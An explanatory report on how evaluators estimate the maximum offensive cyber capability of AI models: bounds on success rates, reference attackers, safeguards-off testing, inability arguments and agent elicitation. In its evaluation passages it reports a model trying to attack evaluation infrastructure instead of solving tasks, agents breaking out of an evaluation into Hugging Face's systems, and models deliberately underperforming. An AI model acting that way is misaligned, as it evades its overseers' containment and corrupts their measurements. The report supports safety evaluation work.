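# Estimating the maximum offensive cyber capability of AI models: elicitation and specialised models

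## What a maximum capability estimate claims

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems, take data from them or disrupt them against their owners' wishes. AI developers and independent evaluators test a model for this ability, usually before release, and developers use the results to decide which protections the model needs and who may use it. Those decisions depend on what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve with the model after a long effort, which may be much more than the test score shows, because the score records only what one team achieved with one set-up. A maximum capability estimate is the best result such an attacker could achieve, as inferred from the test scores.

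A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can issue a command, read the output and choose its next step. The software that provides the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Elicitation is everything that people do after a model's main training to get its best performance on a task, such as writing better prompts, providing tools and a scaffold, using more compute, and fine-tuning.

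### What evaluators test

An intrusion involves several kinds of work. The attacker studies the target, finds a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its makers did not intend) and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Once inside, the attacker moves from machine to machine to reach valuable data or systems, and tries to stay undetected throughout. The taxonomy in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that tests frontier models, also includes writing malware, using existing security tools and tricking employees into giving up access.

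Irregular separates a capability from the domain in which an attacker applies it. For example, vulnerability discovery includes both looking for flaws in a web application from the outside and attacking a workstation whose software the attacker knows, which are very different tasks. A model can be strong in one domain and weak in another, so no single number describes its capability. Irregular leaves planning and orchestration out of the taxonomy because they are not specific to security, but notes that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back. This matters when estimating a maximum because a better scaffold can partly supply planning.

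Most tests belong to one of three families. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a string of characters behind a security weakness, and the agent solves the task by recovering the string. Grading is automatic and attempts are cheap to run. Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 27% on one such exercise for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, sets out the format's well-known weaknesses. The agent is given an explicit objective, so it doesn't face the ambiguity that a real intruder does. Developers use different scaffolds, so their scores are hard to compare. A model's training data may also have included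 a published solution.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many dependent steps. Attacking a range is closer to a real intrusion, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that agents in ranges may face no defenders. Some designers have started to add defenders. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft about a private set of simulated attacks, describes monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees with varying levels of security awareness.

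The remaining family is vulnerability work on real software, such as a browser or an operating system. The evaluator asks the agent to exploit a known flaw or find a new one. ExploitGym, which OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). If an agent finds a new flaw in a heavily defended browser, the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test, but a failure to find one is much harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

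Success at separate tasks does not establish that a model can run an attack from beginning to end. Irregular distinguishes single tasks, paths (a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack) and campaigns (a full simulated attack with several possible routes). It reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own mistakes. Compounding errors explain some of this. An agent that gets each of ten dependent steps right 90% of the time, with no second tries, completes the chain in only about 35% of runs. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. Taken alone, these failures seem to support the opposite conclusion, since a model that passes the parts and fails the whole is less dangerous than its task scores suggest. Irregular's conclusion is more plausible when the attacker contributes, because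 a competent operator, or a scaffold that handles the ordering and the retries, may turn a model's skill at single tasks into a working campaign.

### The quantity and its bounds

Let s(m, e, b) be the success rate of model m on a fixed set of tasks, under elicitation e and inference budget b. The inference budget is the tokens, money or time that the model may spend on an attempt, together with the number of attempts it gets. Next choose a reference attacker, the attacker whose money, skill, time and access the evaluation should represent, and let A be the set of all pairs (e, b) that this attacker can afford. The maximum is then

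M(m, A) = max s(m, e, b), over every pair (e, b) in A.

An estimate of maximum capability has to account for access and skill as well as money. Fine-tuning, for example, requires either the model's weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service, and a complicated scaffold requires somebody who can build it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 5% of the tasks with a plain prompt, 20% with a good scaffold and 45% after fine-tuning, and that no other set-up does better. M is then 20% for an attacker who rents the model from its developer and cannot fine-tune it, and 45% for one who has stolen the weights and can pay for training. An evaluator who tried only the plain prompt would report 5% for either attacker. The elicitation gap is the difference between this measured score and the score with the best elicitation the attacker could use, so it is 15 percentage points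 for the renter and 40 for the thief.

Nobody observes M directly, because nobody tries every pair in A. What the evaluator has is the result for some particular pair (e₀, b₀). If the attacker could afford that pair, then

s(m, e₀, b₀) ≤ M(m, A),

simply because the maximum of a set is at least as large as each of its members. This is the whole of the lower-bound argument, and it requires no theory of how models work. It also carries over to stronger attackers. Anyone who can afford everything in A and more besides has a maximum at least as high.

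The success rate on the left-hand side is an estimate from a limited number of runs, so a measured success rate is evidence for a lower bound rather than the bound itself. Three successes in ten independent runs put the set-up's true rate at roughly 9% or more, with 95% confidence. Reporting the best of many set-ups also biases the estimate upwards. If ten set-ups each have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator runs each one ten times, the chance that at least one scores 50% or better is about 80%. Running the best-scoring set-up again and reporting only the new runs removes this bias.

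Failed runs do not by themselves put an upper bound on M. Ten failures in ten runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the tested set-up's success rate, s(m, e₀, b₀), is below about 26%, and a thousand failures in a thousand runs would lower that bound to 0.3%. Neither figure constrains M, because another affordable set-up might succeed every time. To infer an upper bound on M, the evaluator must also assume something about the untried set-ups, for instance that no affordable improvement would raise the score by more than a certain amount. An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task even when well elicited, depends on such an assumption.

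Developers accept in principle that testing may understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles severe risks, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. To approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, OpenAI tests with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It names fine-tuning as a suitable addition where it plans to release the weights.

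The lower-bound rule fails in two situations. One is a false success, a run that the grader counts as solved although the model did not do what the task was meant to measure. If an evaluator records 40 successes in 100 runs, but in 15 of those successes the model recalled a published solution, only the other 25 support a claim about its skill. OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits from known vulnerabilities, on which its model GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal version that the company then built from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

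Agents can also try to get the answer without solving the task. OpenAI placed decoy targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards. If such an attack had produced the answer, it would have been a false success on the assigned task but decent evidence of a different offensive skill.

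The rule also fails when the successful set-up lies outside A. OpenAI obtained its published Astra scores with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, rather than with the default production configuration. Those scores are a lower bound for an attacker who can get equivalent access, but they can't be treated as one for an attacker with an ordinary account until someone shows that the ordinary safeguards can be bypassed.

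### The thresholds that rest on it

OpenAI's framework uses two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

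For a High model, OpenAI requires stronger security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Automated tests with preset score thresholds give the first indication of whether a model has reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper study, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

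These definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still repeated both Critical conditions in September, when it placed Astra at that level, and it was still using the two levels in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives Critical for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further security training, and High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

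Other developers set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas: the model significantly helps people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack without human intervention. The table paraphrases the other members' wording as of January 2026.

| Developer | What the model must make possible | Attacker in the wording |
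|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and automated exploitation of them, beyond what public research and tools allow | Moderately skilled |
| Anthropic | Significant enhancement or automation of sophisticated destructive attacks, such as zero-day chains, complex malware or stealthy network intrusions | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
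| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate-scale network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch; a separate threshold covers mass fraud | None |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel and effective strategies against hardened targets | Low skill for the former, expert and well-resourced for the latter |

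None of these thresholds is a value of M. They specify no success rate or budget, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that terms such as "significant" require developers to use judgement. A threshold about autonomous attacks could at least be expressed as a value of M, since the model either completes the operation or does not. A threshold about help to novices requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only existing tools, so a high M for an agent working alone does not show whether the model meets it. The Forum also observes that the frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum generally advises developers to decide based on cumulative evidence from several evaluations, though it concedes that the right combination remains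 unclear.

### Errors in either direction

If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a model without the safeguards that its own rules would have required. The thresholds in these rules are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that serves the model from its own computers can restrict access once it discovers the mistake, but it cannot recall weights it has published. A low estimate can also lead to harm before release, because evaluators decide how strictly to isolate a test partly based on what they expect the model to be able to do. In 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke out of the evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen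 isolation and monitoring.

An estimate that is too high wastes money and time, and it takes useful tools away from defenders. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to Constantin. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections, and it warns users that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Restricting access affects defenders because they use the same skills as attackers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, Help Net Security reports, yet only selected customers could use the model at launch. The Frontier Model Forum points out that vetting is hardest on small organisations, which may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. A correct high rating brings the same expense, delays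 and restrictions, which are wasteful only when the rating is wrong. That error is difficult to discover afterwards, because if a dangerous capability never appears, the model may have lacked it or the safeguards may have worked.

OpenAI has leaned towards caution. In December 2025 it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) it said that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, before it had settled the question. This caution is defensible when underestimating capability is so much worse than overestimating it, but an estimate is still needed. Failures alone never yield an upper bound, so a developer could strictly say "cannot rule out" of almost any model. The phrase is informative only if the developer also states which attacker it has in mind and how much untested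 improvement it considers plausible.

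## Choosing the attacker and the version of the model to test

The reference attacker determines which set-ups an evaluator needs to try. Ordinary prompts and off-the-shelf software may be enough to represent a novice with a chatbot subscription. To represent an intelligence service, the evaluator has to allow for custom scaffolds, fine-tuning and months of work.

Developers often leave this choice vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone, collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. Five of the policies describe no cyberattacker. Several others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific description, from the developer Magic, is of an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science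 undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute.

The vagueness is awkward because developers also promise realistic elicitation. Under Microsoft's policy, for example, evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they used to those that attackers have. They can't do this without knowing who the attacker is. Even the appropriate number of attempts depends on the attacker. Zhang points out that one attacker may have the time and money for five tries and another for a hundred.

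### Three reference attackers

In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, defined five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), to help AI companies protect model weights from theft. Each category has rough ceilings on the staff, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) restates the definitions, and the table adapts them to attackers who use AI models. Entries marked "illustrative" are assumptions made for this comparison, and the rest are RAND's ceilings.

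| | Novice with a subscription | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest RAND category | Just below OC1 | OC3 | OC4 |
| Budget for one operation | $1,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expertise | One person with no security training (illustrative) | Ten experienced security professionals | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations |
| Time | Several days | Several months | One year |
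| Access to models | Public service (illustrative) | Public services and open weights (illustrative) | Public services, open weights and stolen weights (illustrative) |

The categories fit reasonably well, with some adjustments. Even OC1 assumes some limited professional experience in security, so a novice falls below the scale. OC2, a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000, lies between the first two columns. OC5 lies beyond the last column. It covers the most capable states' few top-priority operations, with up to 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

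RAND's definitions leave out access to AI models because RAND wrote them about theft. In the table, each stronger attacker keeps the weaker attackers' ways of reaching a model and gains new ones, so a lower bound for the novice also holds for the other two. States do use public services. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts Anthropic's assessment, in November 2025, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available coding agent. Attackers outside the table are harder to rank. Magic's undergraduate has as much money for compute alone as the criminal group has for everything, but has none of the group's staff.

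The budgets cover a whole operation, so the evaluator must also decide how much of the money would go on the model. They can also understate what a state can afford. RAND warns that a state service has usually paid for its tools and infrastructure already and reuses them, which makes the marginal cost of one more attack much lower than the full cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of these states spends $50 million on fine-tuning a stolen model and building a scaffold for it, then uses the result in 100 operations. An evaluator who applied the table literally would rule out this set-up because the initial investment is five times the $10 million ceiling, even though the cost per operation is only $500,000.

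RAND's measure of expertise covers breaking into organisations, and a team can be very good at that without knowing how to get the most out of a model. Zhang therefore rates the two skills separately. On his scale of skill with AI, people at the lowest level only write prompts in existing products. Those at the second level run models on their own machines, those at the third build multi-step agents and tools around them, and those at the fourth alter the weights. People at the highest level advance the field itself. For the criminal group, having at least one of the ten professionals at the third or fourth level may affect the estimate more than another $100,000 would.

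### How much skill elicitation now needs

Two RAND studies from 2026 suggest that novices now have more options. The earlier one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), describes a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains that involved network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a cybersecurity background.

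AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. Those who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was also not significant.

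In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to agents. They ran Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only to get round hung processes. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage for the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the human trial had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours.

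This contrast does not isolate the effect of elicitation, because Sperisen and colleagues changed the models and the software around them at the same time. Their results therefore cannot show how well the 2025 models would have done inside Claude Code. The researchers also operated the agents themselves, so their conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one given how little the prompts contained. In at least one case, an agent saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the headline figures may slightly understate what the agents would need on their own.

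Even so, for tasks of this difficulty an attacker no longer needs security expertise to get strong performance from a model. Claude Code is itself a scaffold, so a novice who uses it benefits from the skill of the people who built it. An evaluator who represents a novice by typing questions into a chat window will therefore underestimate what that novice can do.

The attacker's skill still matters. A test cannot distinguish a weak attacker from a strong one once every set-up solves every task, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to that point. Expertise in building scaffolds still helps on harder work. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a model ranked 15th of 18 rivalled the leader once Booz Allen, a consultancy, had paired it with an attack harness. The $20 result is therefore only a starting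 point for estimating what the criminal group and the state service could do.

### Refusals and the version of the model

Developers train many models to refuse requests that look like preparation for an attack. They also add separate software that screens requests and answers for misuse. Either safeguard can make a capable model look incapable. In the UK AISI trial, Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial thus measured the help people got from safeguarded models, which may be less than the models could give.

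The effect on an automated test is easy to calculate. If a model refuses a fraction r of its attempts and solves a fraction q of the others, its measured success rate is

(1 − r) × q.

A model that refuses 40% of attempts and solves half of the rest scores 30%. Leaving out the refused attempts gives 50%, but this correction assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. That is doubtful if it mostly refuses the most openly offensive tasks, which may also be the hardest. Even rare refusals can greatly lower scores on long tasks. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of a refusal that ends the run, about 40% of runs will end that way however skilled the model is. If a model refuses every task, there is no score to correct. *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of how security agents perform at different levels of spending, includes no result for Claude Fable 5 on Cybench,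 a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, because the model refused. Omitting the result is less misleading than reporting a zero.

Evaluators avoid the problem by testing a safeguards-off version, in which the developer has removed the trained refusals, switched off the filters, or both. Attackers have got past the safeguards on public services, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without filters and train its refusals away. An estimate of maximum capability therefore cannot assume that the safeguards will hold. A version with its filters off but its trained refusals intact may still produce false failures, so evaluators should report separately whether the filters were off and whether the refusals had been removed.

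Removing a model's refusals shows what it could already do, whereas further training on security tasks may teach it something new. Fine-tuning can do both at once, for example when the training examples are complete solutions to hacking problems. The permissive cyber models that some developers offer to vetted customers can also combine both changes. To separate the effects, an evaluator can run the same tasks on three versions: the ordinary model, one without refusals, and one with security training and no refusals. The difference between the first two scores measures how much refusals lower the score, and the difference between the last two measures added skill. This works only if removing refusals did not change the model's skill. A reasonable check is to compare the first two versions on harmless programming tasks, which neither refuses.

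According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test at three stages: before applying any safety measures, to find the maximum capability; after applying them, to see how much they reduce harmful capability; and as close to release as possible, to catch improvements from late training. Testing close to release also matters for estimating the maximum, because if the only version without safeguards is an early one, its score may not reflect skills that the released model gained afterwards.

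Published results identify the tested version in different ways. OpenAI's labels, such as Daybreak Blue permissions for Astra and the absence of production safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, are useful, but readers cannot determine from them alone whether the company relaxed trained refusals, filters or both. UK AISI gives the budget in the caption to a chart of its easier capture-the-flag results for Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models, which had five or ten runs each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. To use such scores as capability estimates, readers need equally specific information about each model's safeguards, because a difference in scores may otherwise reflect how often each model refused the tasks.

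### The inability argument

An inability argument is the simplest case a developer can make for releasing a model, since it requires no claim about safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyber risk in full. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. In simplified form, theirs has six premises:

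1. Known and novel kinds of attack together cover all the cyber risk. The developer tests for the known kinds, and deals with novel ones by monitoring use after release and withdrawing the model if necessary.
2. The developer has found the risk models that matter. A risk model combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
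3. The test tasks and pass marks are good proxies for the real attack. A model that stays below the pass marks could not lift the non-expert to the next tier of skill, which the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. The evaluation set-ups, which may be trials with people, automated agents or agents with human hints, cover the ways the attacker would use the model.
5. The model scored below the pass marks, and the tests contained no serious errors.
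6. The evaluators drew out as much of the model's capability as the risk model requires.

If all six premises hold, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the premises can fail. Novel attacks may cause harm before monitoring catches them, and a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Setting pass marks requires data on how real people perform, and trial participants may lack an attacker's motivation.

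The second premise has another weakness. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the risk models that require the least capability, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning fails if a model helps experts more than novices, and there is some evidence that agents do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. This evidence is limited because the data came from the organiser, Hack The Box, and the competition was not a randomised trial. RAND's trial found weak evidence of the opposite. Since the question is unsettled, developers should directly test how much a model helps experts.

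The sixth premise concerns elicitation. Goemans and colleagues break it into two claims, that the evaluators made a rigorous effort and that the model did not deliberately underperform, and assume that these cover every important source of underelicitation. The effort required depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, the evaluators should combine prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and refine them on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and the gains shrink. Ideally they stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. An independent reviewer should then examine the records and the transcripts of individual runs.

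This is a demanding standard, but it refers only to known methods, while the maximum covers every method the attacker has the resources to use. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some people keep their improvements secret, and that a state may have private data, such as unpublished vulnerabilities, that makes its fine-tuning better than the evaluator's. They therefore propose setting the pass mark conservatively. If a 50% success rate would be dangerous and the evaluators believe untried methods could add at most 20 percentage points, the model has to score below 30%. The margin is adequate only if that belief is correct, and diminishing returns from the methods one team tried are modest evidence about the methods it didn't think of.

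The template is less strict about weak attackers, for whom limited elicitation may suffice. That was sensible in 2024, but Sperisen and colleagues' results make it much less so, because novices can now buy a competent scaffold. If a developer had used trials with chatbot users in 2025 to argue that novices could not complete RAND's harder chains, that argument would have offered little reassurance by April 2026. It might still have been true of the 2025 models, which RAND did not retest, but novices had moved on to better models and tools.

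Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they said so. Developers still do for some models and thresholds. A developer makes an inability argument in practice when it judges a model to be below a capability threshold and therefore omits the safeguards the threshold would trigger. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber as High implied that the model had not reached Critical.

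Developers are finding it harder to argue that their strongest models are unable to cause serious harm. Because OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, its case for releasing the model has to rest on safeguards and restricted access. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument, meaning that the system cannot do the harm given the protections around it. Zhang notes a similar difficulty outside cyber. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". A developer making a control argument still needs to estimate the model's maximum capability in order to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

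### Capability and real-world risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much harm results, and that a benchmark score is relevant to only part of the first factor. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

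Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although language models write persuasive emails cheaply and ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. Another group's count fell sharply that year, apparently because a provider of free domain names had closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that adoption may simply be slow. Machine learning researchers have misjudged threats before. They spent a decade on adversarial examples, inputs altered by calculation to fool a model, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which an attacker used the technique to cause harm in a live system. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models as assistants to attackers. They found the models very compliant but only moderately accurate, and rated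 the risk from this use as moderate.

A risk estimate has to include a model's maximum capability, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that the maximum is not itself a risk estimate, and evaluators should not present it as one. An attacker's willingness to use a model for an operation matters only if the model can contribute to it, and a capability score that is too low will make the result of every later step in the calculation too low. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also observe that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many that an adversary might use, and that adversaries may build better ones.

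The evidence on adoption has also changed since they wrote. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes how the attackers in the Claude Code campaign turned the product into a semi-autonomous agent for offensive operations. One campaign does not establish how common such attacks are, but it shows that a capable group found agents worth using. Sperisen and colleagues' $20 figure is directly relevant to two of the adoption factors, cost and the skill required. It does not measure the ability to evade defences, because the RAND challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of offence alone leave out the help that AI gives to defenders.

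Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask for more realistic models of attackers and for economic measures in evaluations. Specifying a reference attacker with a stated budget partly meets both requests, because the evaluator can compare the cost of a successful attack with that budget. Data on actual misuse would be better, but it becomes available only after release, too late for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

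## Building the agent: prompts, tools and scaffolds

After choosing the reference attacker and the model version, the evaluator has to build an agent at least as good as the one that attacker would build. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing such agents separately from chat, because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the same model.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises a checklist that its evaluation scientists drew up because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Under the checklist, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then find and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They must prevent leakage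 between tuning and test data. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

### The baseline and the pilot run

The baseline should be simple, so that the evaluator can see what each later change adds. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, used a simple baseline in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The paper used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level, but dropped 15 that could not work in its set-up, mostly because they relied on internet resources that no longer existed or were out of reach. The baseline agent could take ten actions per task and saw only its five most recent actions, with at most 500 characters of output from each. Running on GPT-4o, it solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks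 in one attempt.

A pilot run on a few tasks can reveal faults before they spoil an expensive experiment. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, recommends comparing early scores with those the developer has published. A large shortfall may mean that the company serving the model has compressed its weights to save memory, or that the evaluator has formatted the prompts wrongly. Tasks can also be broken. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that revise themselves, reports that only 192 of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a set taken from a university's hacking competitions, would start. If an evaluator counted the other eight as failures, no agent could score above 96%.

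### Separate tasks for development and testing

The evaluator should divide the tasks before changing anything. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for manual exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It treats these percentages as a starting point because the absolute number of tasks matters more. It considers tuning on the final evaluation tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance formally covers automated tests that are simpler than agent runs, but the Network says many of the same practices apply to agents.

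The mistake inflates scores in two ways. First, the best of many versions scores well partly by luck, an effect that a fresh run of the winner removes. Second, the evaluator may have fitted the agent to particular tasks, which rerunning does not correct. Suppose five tuning tasks hide their flags inside image files, and the evaluator adds a prompt telling the agent to check images first. The prompt will help on those five tasks every time, but it may waste the agent's effort on tasks that hide the flag elsewhere, which the evaluator can discover only by testing on new tasks.

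*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) removed ten unsolvable tasks from InterCode-CTF and split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each set. Evaluators should also look for near-copies, since a careless split could put one copy in each set. Turtayev and colleagues found that two InterCode-CTF tasks are identical.

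Many cyber benchmarks are too small to split easily into tuning and test sets. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 tasks. If a quarter were held out for testing and an agent solved five of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. Cyber ranges are even harder to split. UK AISI used only two in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, one with 32 steps and one with seven. An evaluator with so few ranges would have to tune on other, cheaper networks and save both ranges for the final test.

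Held-out tasks measure how well an agent handles unfamiliar targets. A state service that could rehearse against a copy of a target's network might tune its agent to that network. The held-out score would then understate what the service could achieve.

### Repairing gross failures

A gross failure is one that has little to do with the model's hacking skill. Someone with no security training could usually recognise it in the record of a run, and one general repair fixes it across many tasks. Turtayev and colleagues found several. Their agents often recovered the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so the researchers raised the limit from ten turns to twelve. They let the agent see its whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. They also turned on a feature that forces GPT-4o to reply in a fixed format, which helped it write valid commands and submit flags correctly.

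These repairs can matter as much as cleverer designs. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks when it had five attempts at each. They then changed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. Removing the fixed reply format reduced the total to 73, the largest drop apart from switching to a smaller model. Cutting the turns from 30 to ten reduced it to 77, and cutting the time limit for each command from five minutes to ten seconds reduced it to 78. Differences of three or four tasks are too small to rank the components reliably.

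Changing one component at a time also misses interactions. If two repairs solve the same problem, removing either one lowers the agent's performance only a little, although removing both might lower it a lot. A factorial experiment captures these interactions by testing the changes in combination.

### Tools and prompts

The best recent evidence on tools comes from *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 NYU CTF Bench challenges. It compared Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of the Linux operating system, with a customised version of Kali Linux, which is made for security testers and had more than 100 security tools already installed. The agents' success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher in the Kali environment.

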